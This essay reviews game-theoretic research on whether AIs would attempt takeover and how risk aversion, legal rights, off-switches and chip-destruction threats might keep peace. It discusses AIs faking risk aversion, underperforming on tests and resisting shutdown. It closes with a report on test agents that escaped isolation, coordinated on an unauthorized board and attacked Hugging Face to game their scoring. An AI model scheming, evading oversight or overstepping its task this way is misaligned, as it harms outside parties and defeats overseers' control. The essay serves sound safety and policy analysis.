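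### Paying an AI that dislikes gambles

How much humans would have to offer an AI to keep it from attempting a takeover depends on its attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral, caring only about the average number of paperclips, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. It might not believe such an offer, and if humans did hand over that share, it could use the wealth to seize the rest.

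Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the last. Their example is an AI that assigns w dollars a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w). Its utility approaches 1 as its wealth grows but never reaches it, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to the AI than $1,000. Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of winning a rebellion and ends up with nothing if it fails. Even if it thinks humans are only 51 percent likely to keep their promise to pay, it will cooperate for an offer of about $394. Spread over time at a 10 percent annual discount rate, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

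The AI's price depends more on its trust that it will be paid than on its exact degree of risk aversion. If its risk aversion were 10,000 times weaker, the AI would accept $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which a company might gladly pay for superhuman work. If the AI put the chance of payment at 90 percent, the price in the first example would fall to about $81, but at 50 percent or less, no sum would be enough.

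That condition excludes Saklakov's AI, because no payment can be more likely than a takeover that always succeeds. Risk aversion would make that AI more dangerous, since takeover is certain to work and staying under human control carries a risk of shutdown. With γ at 0.99 and h at 0.01 again, and the utility function above with one period's reward counted as a dollar, the AI would give up as many as about 53 periods of reward for a takeover, by this report's calculation, compared with 48.75 if it were risk-neutral. Forethought accepts that its proposal would not restrain extremely powerful AIs and, like Redwood Research, recommends making deals with weaker ones first.

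An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it could work for a 51 percent chance of being paid $394, or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it. The AI in the example would work, but a much more cautious one would steal. Developers would have to aim for an AI that is cautious enough not to gamble on world domination, but not so cautious that it steals a small sum because stealing is safer.

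Early experiments suggest that training can make an AI more risk-averse. A developer cannot safely offer an AI a real chance to conquer the world, so Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned from small gambles carries over to much larger ones in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. According to Forethought, it carried over substantially but imperfectly.

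In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instill risk aversion as part of an AI's character. They wrote first-person descriptions, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four open models to behave as though the description were always in their prompt. They then gave the models choices between gambles. For example, an AI with $70,000 in the bank might choose between an 86 percent chance of winning $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of winning $890,000, losing everything if the gamble fails. The second gamble is worth far more on average, but an AI with the intended preferences takes the first because it carries a lower risk of ruin.

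The training made the models substantially more risk-averse, though more fully in two of Google's Gemma models than in two of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the researchers changed the form of the question, such as by hiding the choice in a larger task, the best Qwen models still chose as intended at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on sample gambles. On Gemma, this simpler training did as well or better. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious on gambles designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion, and excessive caution could lead an AI to steal.

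All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. In Saklakov's terms, that lowers γ and weakens the case for takeover. But an impatient AI cares less about later wages, which matters because Forethought wants to delay payment for work that humans cannot yet evaluate, such as safety research. The experiments recorded only hypothetical choices about money, so they don't show what the models would do if they had a chance to escape.

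Scheming is a harder problem because an AI that already wanted vast resources could pretend to be risk-averse during training and rebel once deployed. Forethought accepts that its method would fail against such an AI but argues that the training would make one less likely to emerge. Many different final goals are compatible with risk aversion, so developers would not have to instill exactly the right one.

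Even an AI that sincerely preferred a small payment might not get a job. Forethought hopes that AIs would accept money to reveal their misalignment and then do useful work. A reader commenting on *Risk-Averse AIs* replies that people would take a failed takeover attempt much more seriously than a confession a laboratory had paid for. The reader also doubts that companies would want to deploy an AI they knew to be misaligned, and expects them to keep retraining it instead. An AI that foresaw this would weigh the retraining against the payment when deciding whether to confess.

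## What could make peace pay more than attack, and for how long?

Legal penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects humans to delete it, so Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights to make peace more attractive. Because humans would have to keep honoring those rights, the rights must also leave humans better off than attacking would.

### Protection from the worst treatment

The mildest proposal is to protect AIs only from what they would least want, such as needless deletion or retraining. These protections resemble laws against cruelty to animals. They would give an AI no time or resources of its own, and its owner could still make it work around the clock. Salib and Goldstein model the result by letting humans either exploit the AI or ignore it, while the AI either attacks or obeys. The humans' payoff comes first:

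| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Humans exploit | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Only the top right cell differs from the original matrix. There, the AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. That is enough to prevent a war, because neither side would gain by switching to its other move. But the peace lasts only while humans keep exploiting the AI. If they were kinder and ignored it, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking them.

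The transfer from humans to the AI must be more than P − S, the 1,000 that the AI would gain by fighting back, and less than T − R, the 2,000 that humans would gain by taking everything from an obedient AI instead of ignoring it. A suitable transfer therefore exists only if T − R is greater than P − S. In Salib and Goldstein's alternative matrix, T is 3,999, so the upper limit is 999 and no transfer works. They conclude that such protections are too fragile to rely on, because nobody knows the real payoffs that precisely.

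The model exaggerates how fragile peace is. Lowering T represents a more destructive attack, but the lower T also applies when humans exploit an obedient AI, where nobody attacks. If exploitation wasted nothing, the two sides would still have 6,000 to share, and any transfer between 1,000 and 3,000 would keep the peace.

The cutoff is also less sharp than it looks, according to a calculation that is not in the article. If T is 3,999 and humans transfer 1,100, there is an equilibrium in which both sides vary their moves. Humans exploit the AI and the AI obeys, each about 91 percent of the time. There is no equilibrium in which each side always makes the same move. A 9 percent chance of attack is far from safe, but war is certain in the original matrix.

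Salib and Goldstein's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that humans always have a reason to withdraw the protections, because everything the protections give the AI comes from humans. This is especially so if humans see the AI growing stronger. Factory farming suggests that humans seldom give up much to protect others out of kindness. An AI that expects humans to withdraw the protections will attack while it can.

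### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the same rights companies have to make contracts, own property, and sue those who harm them. Contracts matter most, because without them an ordinary sale is a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, both sides get 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays, and 1 if neither does. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets 0. If the seller can sue, the court makes the buyer pay, and after legal costs each side ends up with 2. Since cheating now brings only 2 instead of the 3 from an honest sale, both sides keep their word.

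A contract between humans and an AI not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce a deal in which humans trade computing time to an AI for a vaccine, and the two sides can make such deals repeatedly.

Contracts would mean little to an AI without the other rights. Salib told Filan that if an AI had a digital wallet today, the coins in it would legally belong to the AI's owner. If humans were free to destroy an AI, their offers to it would really be threats. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of the merchants it accused. Foreigners who had lent money to those merchants could not get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

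These commercial rights would also limit a company's control over its AI. Salib agreed with Filan that an AI could not bargain freely if its maker could direct all its time or shut it off for negotiating with someone else. The AI would need a right not to be turned off, and it could leave the company's computers. Filan doubted that anyone could make money by building such AIs. Salib suggested that an AI might owe its maker a share of its revenue until investors had earned a fixed maximum return. But that share would work like a tax and prevent some of the trades that are supposed to keep the peace.

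In the full model, each side earns 3 from every round of trade, while attacking a peaceful partner earns 5,000 and ends trade forever. A trader overtakes the attacker after 1,667 rounds, with 5,001. Humans also gain from trade, which gives them a reason to keep their promise that they don't have with basic protections.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human groups to support the idea that trade reduces hostility. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the idea plausible, but they are weaker evidence about cases where one side might soon be able to do without the other, which the groups in these studies had little reason to expect.

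### How patient the traders have to be

In the calculation that gives 1,667 rounds, a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. That is true only if the players are very patient. If γ is the discount factor, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − γ) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, the players need 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. At 0.999, the total stays below 3,000 however long they trade.

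How patient the two sides must be for peace to pay more than attack depends on how often they trade. If they trade once a year, a side that values next year's gains even 0.1 percent less than this year's would rather attack. If they trade once a day, a side could value next year's gains almost 20 percent less and still prefer peace. The payoffs are invented, so neither figure is a forecast. In general, trade has to produce value quickly compared with what an attacker could seize.

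A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. Suppose the two sides trade once a day, and each day there is a 0.06 percent chance that trade stops for good, for example because a new invention makes one side's goods worthless. Trade then lasts about four and a half years on average, and even a perfectly patient AI would expect to gain no more from trading than from attacking. Salib acknowledged to Filan that the model has only two players and no discount rate, and said it was meant to build intuition.

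The model understates the value of trade in one respect, because it counts the gains from trade but not what the traders already own. If each side also kept the 3,000 that it has in the original matrix when both are peaceful, trade would pay more than attack after 667 rounds, and γ would have to exceed only 0.9985. This correction would apply more to humans than to an AI that began with no property.

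The model is too optimistic in how it treats past earnings. An attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if the attack wiped out everything it had earned before. More realistically, an AI that had traded for 1,667 rounds would keep its 5,001 and add 5,000 to it. In every round it would then face the same choice between 5,000 now and the value of future trade, so a long history of peaceful trade would not make attacking less tempting.

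The incentive to attack could grow if humans had saved their own 5,001, because a successful attacker could take that too. With about 10,000 to win, the AI would keep the peace only if γ were above 0.9997.

The result in the article's appendix also depends on the assumption that attackers lose their earlier gains. The appendix uses smaller numbers and only three rounds. Cooperation adds 4 to each side's total in every round, while attacking a peaceful partner ends the game and leaves the attacker with a total of 10. Three rounds of cooperation bring 12, so cooperating is better. But if attackers kept their earlier gains, a player who had cooperated twice would have 8, and attacking in the last round would raise that to 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round. Each could foresee this, so they would also attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first. Salib and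 Goldstein say elsewhere that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end, which is right if attackers keep their earlier gains.

### Peace that still needs trust

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, peace is not always the best move, because a side facing an attacker still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein point out that the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. They argue that the players should still cooperate, partly because cooperation is risk-dominant.

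That requires trade to be worth more than 6,000, not just more than 5,000. If the opponent is equally likely to trade or attack, attacking is worth 3,000 on average and trading is worth half the value of a peaceful future. Without discounting, peace becomes risk-dominant after 2,001 rounds. The confidence that a side needs in its partner falls quickly as trade becomes more valuable:

| Discount factor per round | Value of endless trade | How sure a side must be that the other will trade |
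|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Attack pays more even if the side is certain |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | 100 percent |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 50 percent |
| 0.9997 | 10,000 | 17 percent |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 4 percent |

Salib and Goldstein are therefore right about a very prosperous peace but not about one that is only slightly better than attacking. In the first-round table in their appendix, for example, a player who cooperates gets 12 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner ends the game. A player who ends the game gets 10 or 2 in the same two cases. Both moves average 6 when the partner is equally likely to do either, so the two equilibria tie on risk dominance. Salib and Goldstein nevertheless call cooperation the only risk-dominant equilibrium.

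In a stag hunt, law can help by showing each side what the other intends. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights before they are strong enough to be dangerous. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so granting it rights early would mean giving some of that up, which is more convincing than a promise. Courts and police would also know whose side to take.

The conditions for such trust are mostly missing today. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) lists three problems: even developers cannot see what an AI's goals are, AIs have no reason to think that humans are looking after their welfare, and AIs have no recourse against humans who break their word. A right to sue would address the lack of recourse. Granting rights early might also give AIs some reason to think that humans are looking after their welfare, but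 it would not help developers see an AI's goals.

Many people object to AI rights because such rights would limit what humans can do. *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, an essay updated in January 2026, quotes an interview in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called such rights "a huge mistake" because humans would no longer be allowed to shut AIs down. The essay argues in response that the law has always balanced competing human rights, and that no group has to give up all of its rights for another group to have some.

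Salib and Goldstein expect that if some AIs tried to seize power and failed, people would unite against them, and AIs' legal rights would do little to stop the response. That may reassure Bengio, but it is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's own argument. The more easily humans can set aside AIs' rights in an emergency, the less an AI can rely on those rights, and humans would decide what counts as an emergency.

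### Making an attack cost more

An AI with money and legal standing has something to lose, so ordinary penalties can deter it. Humans could fine it or bar it from some kinds of business, as they do with a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein would use these penalties to stop AIs from preparing for a takeover. Their proposed rules would forbid an AI to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. The rules would also require it to report how it uses its computers.

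The fine would depend on how far the violation moved the AI toward being uncontrollable, since secretly gaining power may harm nobody at first. Such fines could discourage early steps toward uncontrollability if humans noticed them. They would not deter an AI that expected to win a war and leave no one able to collect the fine.

To deter the attack itself, humans have to reduce what the AI can expect to gain from it. Some people have proposed a global off-switch, a set of procedures for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI. Critics doubt that it would work reliably, but Salib and Goldstein reply that even a switch that only sometimes worked would make an attack riskier.

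With the original payoffs, a switch that defeats an attack on peaceful humans more than 40 percent of the time is enough to keep the peace. If trade raises the value of peace to 4,000, a success rate above 20 percent is enough. Trade and a switch may therefore keep the peace together even when neither would alone.

An off-switch deters an AI only if the AI expects humans to leave it alone when it stays peaceful. If it expects an attack anyway, it gets nothing by staying peaceful. A switch that worked 40 percent of the time would reduce the AI's payoff for fighting back from 1,000 to 600, which is still more than zero. Humans could also use the switch to attack first. In Saklakov's model, a greater risk of shutdown makes takeover more attractive because the AI has less to lose. The switch would therefore have to be easy to use against a rebellious AI but hard to use against a peaceful one.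 That would be difficult to design, and it might be harder still to prove that the switch works that way.

Purely defensive technology, such as better locks on power stations and laboratories, avoids some of this difficulty. With it, humans also lose less if the AI attacks while they stay peaceful, so they have less reason to strike first.

### Threatening the chips

Another way to deter an attack is to destroy what the attacker wants. Retreating armies have burned their own crops to keep them from the enemy, though this also starved their own people. Salib and Goldstein think humans could use this strategy against an AI with less harm to themselves, because the two sides value different things. A system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency might greatly harm an AI, while humans could do most of their ordinary computing on older kinds of hardware. They compare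 such a system to Russia's Dead Hand, which could launch nuclear weapons automatically even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

With the original payoffs, the threat would work if carrying it out would destroy more than 40 percent of the value the AI expected to win. An AI that already had large stocks of chips, or could rebuild the factories itself, would lose much less. Humans might also lose more than Salib and Goldstein suppose if hospitals, banks and power companies had come to depend on AI.

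The threat also has to be believable. Once humans have lost, destroying the factories gains them nothing except revenge, so an AI might expect them to surrender the factories intact in return for better treatment. An automatic system solves that problem because it doesn't leave the decision to humans, but a false alarm could destroy an industry in peacetime. Humans would also have to tell the AI enough about the system to convince it, and the same information might help the AI disable the system.

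A chip threat does not improve humans' chances of winning if they strike first. In that respect it is safer than an off-switch and more like the submarines that let a nuclear power retaliate after being hit. It also makes war more destructive for the AI, which widens the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war.

The system itself could become a target. If a surprise attack could disable it, the AI would have a new reason to strike first. Humans who suspected this would have a reason to use the system early or to attack before they lost it. Such a threat therefore makes peace more secure only if the AI cannot quickly remove it. Even then, it reduces the AI's wish to attack for gain but not its fear of being attacked.

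### Would a stronger AI still need human workers?

Both kinds of incentive for peace weaken as AI grows more capable. An AI could ignore the cost of war only if it were almost sure of winning, had cheap weapons that left its future property undamaged, and could act too quickly for the losers to destroy anything out of spite. Salib and Goldstein infer that such an AI would have to be extremely powerful. But several smaller improvements could have a similar effect, since anything that makes victory cheaper or more likely brings attack closer to being worthwhile.

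The value of human labor is more controversial. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that could do every job better than any human could still benefit from hiring one, because of comparative advantage. Someone slower can be worth hiring if your own time is valuable enough. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Doing her own taxes would cost Alice $500 in lost earnings, so she does better to hire Betty.

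An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to be short of time, but it might be short of chips. Suppose its only goal is to find prime numbers. Any chip it uses to control a maintenance robot could be used to search for primes instead, so it might pay humans to look after its servers. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a better use for its chips than maintenance.

The argument works only if the AI's scarcest resource is one that humans don't consume. Humans can live without advanced chips but not without energy. If energy limited the AI, it would do better to maintain its own servers, seize the world's power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". They think a powerful AI might overcome an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, making chips the limit again.

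In the June 2025 interview, Filan also pointed out that comparative advantage guarantees that some wage would benefit both sides, but not that humans could live on it. He added that explaining a job to a human might take the AI more effort than doing it. For example, its servers might be so delicate that a human cleaning them would have to learn which parts a certain broom could touch. Salib accepted both points and said that if there were far more workers than jobs, wages could fall almost to zero and everyone would die.

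### The share that humans need

The most thorough criticism is *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), which examines when humans would be at least as well off as they were before AI. This is a stricter condition than peace, because humans could accept a bad deal just to avoid something worse. In the model, the AI does not care about humans, and the two sides divide a fixed stock of resources such as land and energy.

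The AI has two possible reasons to leave humans a share. It may produce less without them, and they may be able to damage it if negotiations fail. Humans can keep their old standard of living only if these two losses, measured as fractions of the AI's output, add up to more than the share they need. Technology reduces that share. In the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, humans need only a fifth of the resources if AI has made their resources five times as productive.

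Suppose humans hold a fifth of all resources. With the whole stock, the AI could produce 100 units of whatever it wants if humans helped, and 95 if they didn't. In peace, it has human help but only four-fifths of the resources, so it produces 80. If it takes everything and loses human help, it produces 95, a gain of 15. Humans could deter the attack if they could destroy 20 units, because the AI would then end up with only 75.

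| | AI's output in peace | AI's output after seizing everything | Damage needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human help adds 5 percent | 80 | 95 | More than 15 |
| The same help, with an AI ten times as productive | 800 | 950 | More than 150 |
| Human help adds 30 percent | 80 | 70 | None |

(The percentages are shares of what the AI could produce from all resources with human help.)

When the AI becomes ten times as productive, a threat to destroy 20 units no longer deters it. But if the AI depended on humans for 30 percent of its output, it would lose by attacking no matter how capable it became.

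This is Mohseni's real disagreement with Salib and Goldstein. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade becomes more valuable as AI improves, because the AI's time and chips become more valuable. In the example, the value of human help to the AI does rise, from 5 units to 50, but the land and energy that humans use also become ten times as valuable to it. Comparative advantage shows that human work is worth something, but to keep the peace without threats, that work has to be worth more to the AI than the resources that humans hold.

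Competition among humans makes the problem worse. Mohseni argues that if several groups can supply the same work, the AI can play them against one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, keep their bargaining power, but they don't have to share the benefits with everyone else. A threat to withhold chips might therefore protect the company or government that controls them better than it protects humanity.

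Mohseni gives the example of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, though the animals were no worse at pulling plows than before. Salib and Goldstein prefer to compare humans to small cleaner fish, which swim safely into predators' mouths to eat debris from their teeth and are spared for as long as the predators need the cleaning.

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become less dependent on humans as it improves. If new kinds of work for humans kept appearing, trade could keep supporting peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might pay to train humans for such work, much as American companies invest in workers abroad. When a reader asked online whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein replied that a key question was whether humans would keep an absolute or comparative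 advantage in producing something.

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) supports rights for AIs while admitting that they appear risky. Mohseni attributes to him the argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees if the AI can get all it wants without taking anything from humans. An AI that always wants more will eventually want what humans have, and it could get much of it without a war by outbidding them for land and energy.

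### If both sides can see the end coming

Trade can fail to keep the peace long before human labor loses its value. If both sides know when trade will stop keeping the peace, they can expect a war then, and each has a reason to attack before the other does. Trade could also bring the danger closer. In Filan's example, a human sends an AI some chips in return for treating a mole, and the AI uses the time before treatment to become better at war. Salib said we should be "medium worried" about this and agreed that a predictable war in the near future would lead to war now.

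Salib therefore thinks it matters that neither side is sure when trade will stop being worthwhile. Filan replied that humans should then avoid studying the question, or at least not tell the AI what they find. Peace that depends on this uncertainty is fragile, particularly if the AI is better at economics than humans are. Salib also suggested that the two sides use the early years of trade to agree on rules for the later ones. An AI might accept slower progress in return for its rights if it preferred a secure income to a gamble on winning everything.

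Mohseni also recommends making such commitments early, while humans can still stop the development of more independent AI. Later agreements would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. But humans should not decide whether to stop based only on how capable an AI is, since every capable AI, including a well-meaning one, would then have a reason to do badly on tests.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is worth trying even if it only postpones a war, because without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack at once. They make an exception for the case where an AI uses its earnings to become so strong that humans would have no chance in the later war, though they might have won the earlier one. Their claim that rights would do more good than harm depends heavily on the assumption that humans and AI start in a prisoner's dilemma. If they would have kept the peace anyway, because attacks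 usually fail or aren't worth the losses, rights could cause a war by making an AI rich enough to overcome those obstacles.

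## Are real humans and AI systems like the players in the models?

Most of these models treat humanity and AI as two opposing players and assume that each does whatever is best for itself. In practice, a company or government would probably decide for the human side, and several AIs might have a stake in the outcome. AI agents have also begun to attack outsiders during tests, which provides some evidence about what motivates them.

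### The company and everyone else

Salib and Goldstein attribute humanity's wish to attack to the company that owns the AI, which would suffer only part of the harm if the AI fought back. In an invented example, a company would gain $20 billion by replacing a misaligned AI, with a 1 percent chance that the AI would retaliate and do $5 trillion of damage. The damage comes to $50 billion on average, so people as a whole would lose a net $30 billion. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is only $10 billion and it would go ahead even if it were liable for all the damage.

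Competition can also have the opposite effect and make a company too slow to act. *From Conflict to Coexistence* replaces humanity with the laboratory that built the AI. The laboratory worries mainly about bankruptcy and its rivals, and shutting down its best system could let a rival overtake it. It therefore has good reason to delete an AI it can replace, but may keep running one its business depends on, even if that one is more dangerous.

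The essay tries several human players and several degrees of dependence between humans and the AI. Each entry below lists one side's payoffs in the order T, R, P, S:

| Human player | Humans' payoffs | AI's payoffs | Equilibria in single moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, moderate mutual dependence | 3,000 / 3,500 / 500 / 0 | 4,000 / 3,500 / 500 / 0 | Both attack |
| Humanity, deep mutual dependence | 2,000 / 4,000 / 500 / 0 | 3,000 / 4,000 / 500 / 0 | Both peaceful, or both attack |
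| Laboratory, while the AI still needs it | 2,000 / 4,000 / 500 / 0 | 1,500 / 4,000 / 200 / 0 | Both peaceful, or both attack |
| Laboratory, once the AI can survive without it | 2,000 / 4,000 / 800 / 0 | 5,000 / 4,000 / 800 / 0 | Both attack |
| National government | 1,500 / 3,500 / 1,000 / 400 | 1,800 / 3,500 / 700 / 200 | Both peaceful, or both attack |

In every row, the human player prefers peace if the AI is peaceful. War is the only equilibrium in the two rows where the AI gains by attacking peaceful humans. The laboratory's preferences hardly change as its AI matures. Peace breaks down because the AI's payoff for a successful attack rises from 1,500 to 5,000 once it has other computers and partners to rely on. Against a government, the AI gets only 1,800 for winning, since power stations and data centers would start to fail without people to maintain them.

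The essay overstates the risk of conflict in the game with a government. With its payoffs, each side does better to stay peaceful unless it thinks the other is more than about 77 percent likely to attack, so peace is the risk-dominant equilibrium. The essay concludes that the game leans strongly toward conflict because it has an equilibrium in which each side attacks at random about 77 percent of the time, but in a stag hunt that percentage is the threshold above which attacking becomes the better choice. Peace is safer still between the young AI and its laboratory. The laboratory would have to be 80 percent sure of an attack before striking, and the AI 93 percent sure. All of these payoffs are invented, and a somewhat larger prize for the AI would undo the result.

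### A third move

The essay also gives each side an option between attack and ignore. The AI can entrench itself, which means becoming so useful that removing it would be costly, while quietly keeping backups and winning allies. The government can manage the AI's integration. It might grant the AI more computing power in stages and a minority of seats in the legislature, perhaps 15 percent, and build data centers that only human staff can maintain. The government's payoff comes first:

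| | AI attacks | AI ignores | AI entrenches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government attacks | 500, 500 | 1,500, 0 | 1,000, 500 |
| Government ignores | 0, 3,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | 4,100, 4,500 |
| Government integrates | 500, 2,500 | 4,500, 4,200 | 4,800, 4,800 |

Both sides do best when the AI entrenches and the government integrates. The essay calls this the only equilibrium in which each side picks a single move, but mutual attack is one too. A side facing an attacker gets 500 whether it attacks or takes its new option, so it gains nothing by switching. Mutual attack is precarious, though, because the new option is never worse than attacking and is better if the opponent turns out to be peaceful.

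That hopeful result depends on fighting back and the new option having exactly equal payoffs, and both numbers are invented. If fighting back had even a slightly higher payoff, mutual attack would be a strict equilibrium again, although each side would attack only if it were almost certain that the other would.

Jervis's question of whether defense looks different from offense is a bigger problem for the scheme. The matrix treats entrenchment and attack as separate moves, but a government watching an AI make backups and win allies might not know whether the AI was entrenching itself or attacking.

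### Several AIs and several groups of humans

When there is more than one AI, each can be in danger from the others as well as from humans. Saklakov suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might attack humans early to get ahead of the other. The version of Saklakov's model in which takeovers can fail illustrates how strong this motive could be. Suppose γ is again 0.99 and the AI gives up one period's reward to make an attempt. If humans have a 0.1 percent chance per period of shutting it down, it attacks only if its chance of winning is at least 93 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance per period that a rival AI takes over and deletes it, and its own takeover would remove the rival as well, it needs only a 49 percent chance of winning.

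Human promises would do little to stop such an AI from attacking. Even if it were certain that humans would never shut it down, it would still attack if it had a 52 percent chance of winning, because humans can't promise that the rival will behave well.

A rival can also make an attack harder. If an AI has a 60 percent chance of beating humans and must then beat a rival AI at the same odds, its overall chance falls to 36 percent, too low to justify the attempt in this example. Saklakov mentions that humans might try to use AIs against each other in this way, as states have done with the balance of power.

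It is hard to say whether rival AIs would side with humans. An AI that is doing well has a lot to lose if a different AI takes over, and it may see any system about to match its abilities as a threat. But two AIs might also agree to share the gains. DiGiovanni imagines AIs bargaining over how to divide computing power, or over which values to train into a successor they build together. If AIs can make binding promises to each other and humans cannot, AIs may find it easier to ally with each other than with humans. However, DiGiovanni's model has only two parties at a time, so it does not cover humans making a rival offer.

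Saklakov conjectures, without proof, that if even one of several AIs would lose nothing by seizing power, every equilibrium involves some conflict. That conflict could be small. For example, humans might delete one weak system while the others carry on working. More worryingly, Saklakov also suggests that a single attack would force everyone else to react until all of them were at war. Whether this would happen depends on what the others stand to gain. If the aggressor is likely to lose and the others benefit from peace, they would do better to help stop the aggressor.

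The number of AIs also affects the chance that at least one is willing to attack. If 20 independently built AIs each have a 5 percent chance of being willing, that chance is 64 percent. If the 20 are copies of one system, it stays near 5 percent, but if that system is willing, humans face all 20.

Humans may be divided as well. Saklakov points out that some groups might want to shut an AI down while others wanted to keep it running for profit or military advantage. A group that feared its rivals' use of an AI might try to win the AI over first, and the groups could end up bidding for its loyalty. An AI that would never have attacked all of humanity might then find it worthwhile to help one group defeat another. The two-player matrix doesn't include this outcome, in which some humans win.

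### Players who care about more than their own payoff

A player in these models may have any goals, but it never gives weight to the other side's success or to a moral rule. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* considers players that do. One alternative to a Nash equilibrium is a Berge equilibrium, in which each player makes the move that is best for the other. In Salib and Goldstein's matrix, a player is always better off if its opponent ignores it than if its opponent attacks, so mutual peace is a Berge equilibrium. If only one side plays this way and the other attacks, the peaceful side gets 0.

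The paper has more confidence in players who keep to their own moral norms even when they lose by it. In the same matrix, an AI will stay peaceful whatever humans do if breaking a norm against attacking is as bad for it as losing more than 2,000. If breaking the norm is only as bad as losing 1,500, the AI will attack peaceful humans, for a net payoff of 3,500, but submit to humans who attack. A norm that forbids only unprovoked attacks turns the game into a stag hunt if breaking it is as bad as losing more than 2,000, so humans would still have to convince the AI that they were peaceful.

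Another suggestion is a shared signal, such as a public constitution or an agreed scientific assessment of the risks, from which both sides can learn what to expect of each other. Like other kinds of reassurance, this could help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, whose work the paper discusses, also models humans and AI as players in a stag hunt. He thinks that if there is a moderate chance the AI is cooperative, humans should surrender before it has to decide whether to attack. With the payoffs for deep mutual dependence, humans would get 4,000 from surrendering to a cooperative AI, 0 from surrendering to a hostile one, and 500 from war. If war were the only alternative, surrendering would be better whenever the AI was more than 12.5 percent likely to be cooperative.

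The paper objects that Totschnig allows humans only to attack or surrender and gives each side only one turn. Adding a third option changes the numbers a lot. If humans could stay armed, show goodwill and have an even chance of peace, their expected payoff would be 2,250, and they should surrender only if they were more than 56 percent sure they could trust the AI.

### What moved the agents that attacked Hugging Face

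In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models, without any instruction to do so. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate and carried out the attack together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a study of the incident for Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

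They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent took part soon after learning of it, and at least one refused because it judged the attack malicious.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Between 30 and 40 percent of the tasks could not be solved in the way the instructions required, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to find the answers. Many also seemed inclined to help their peers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realized that what they were doing was unethical and outside their task.

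This fits the models in one respect. An agent with an impossible task is sure to fail if it is honest, so it has little to lose by cheating, much like an AI that already expects humans to delete it. But the models mostly assume that players know what each outcome is worth to them, and the hundreds of agents that attacked the company did not. Within hours they had a general way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, yet they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

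The agents acted more like a single player than one might expect. About 95 percent were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two kinds worked together. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information, which a purely self-interested agent would have left to others.

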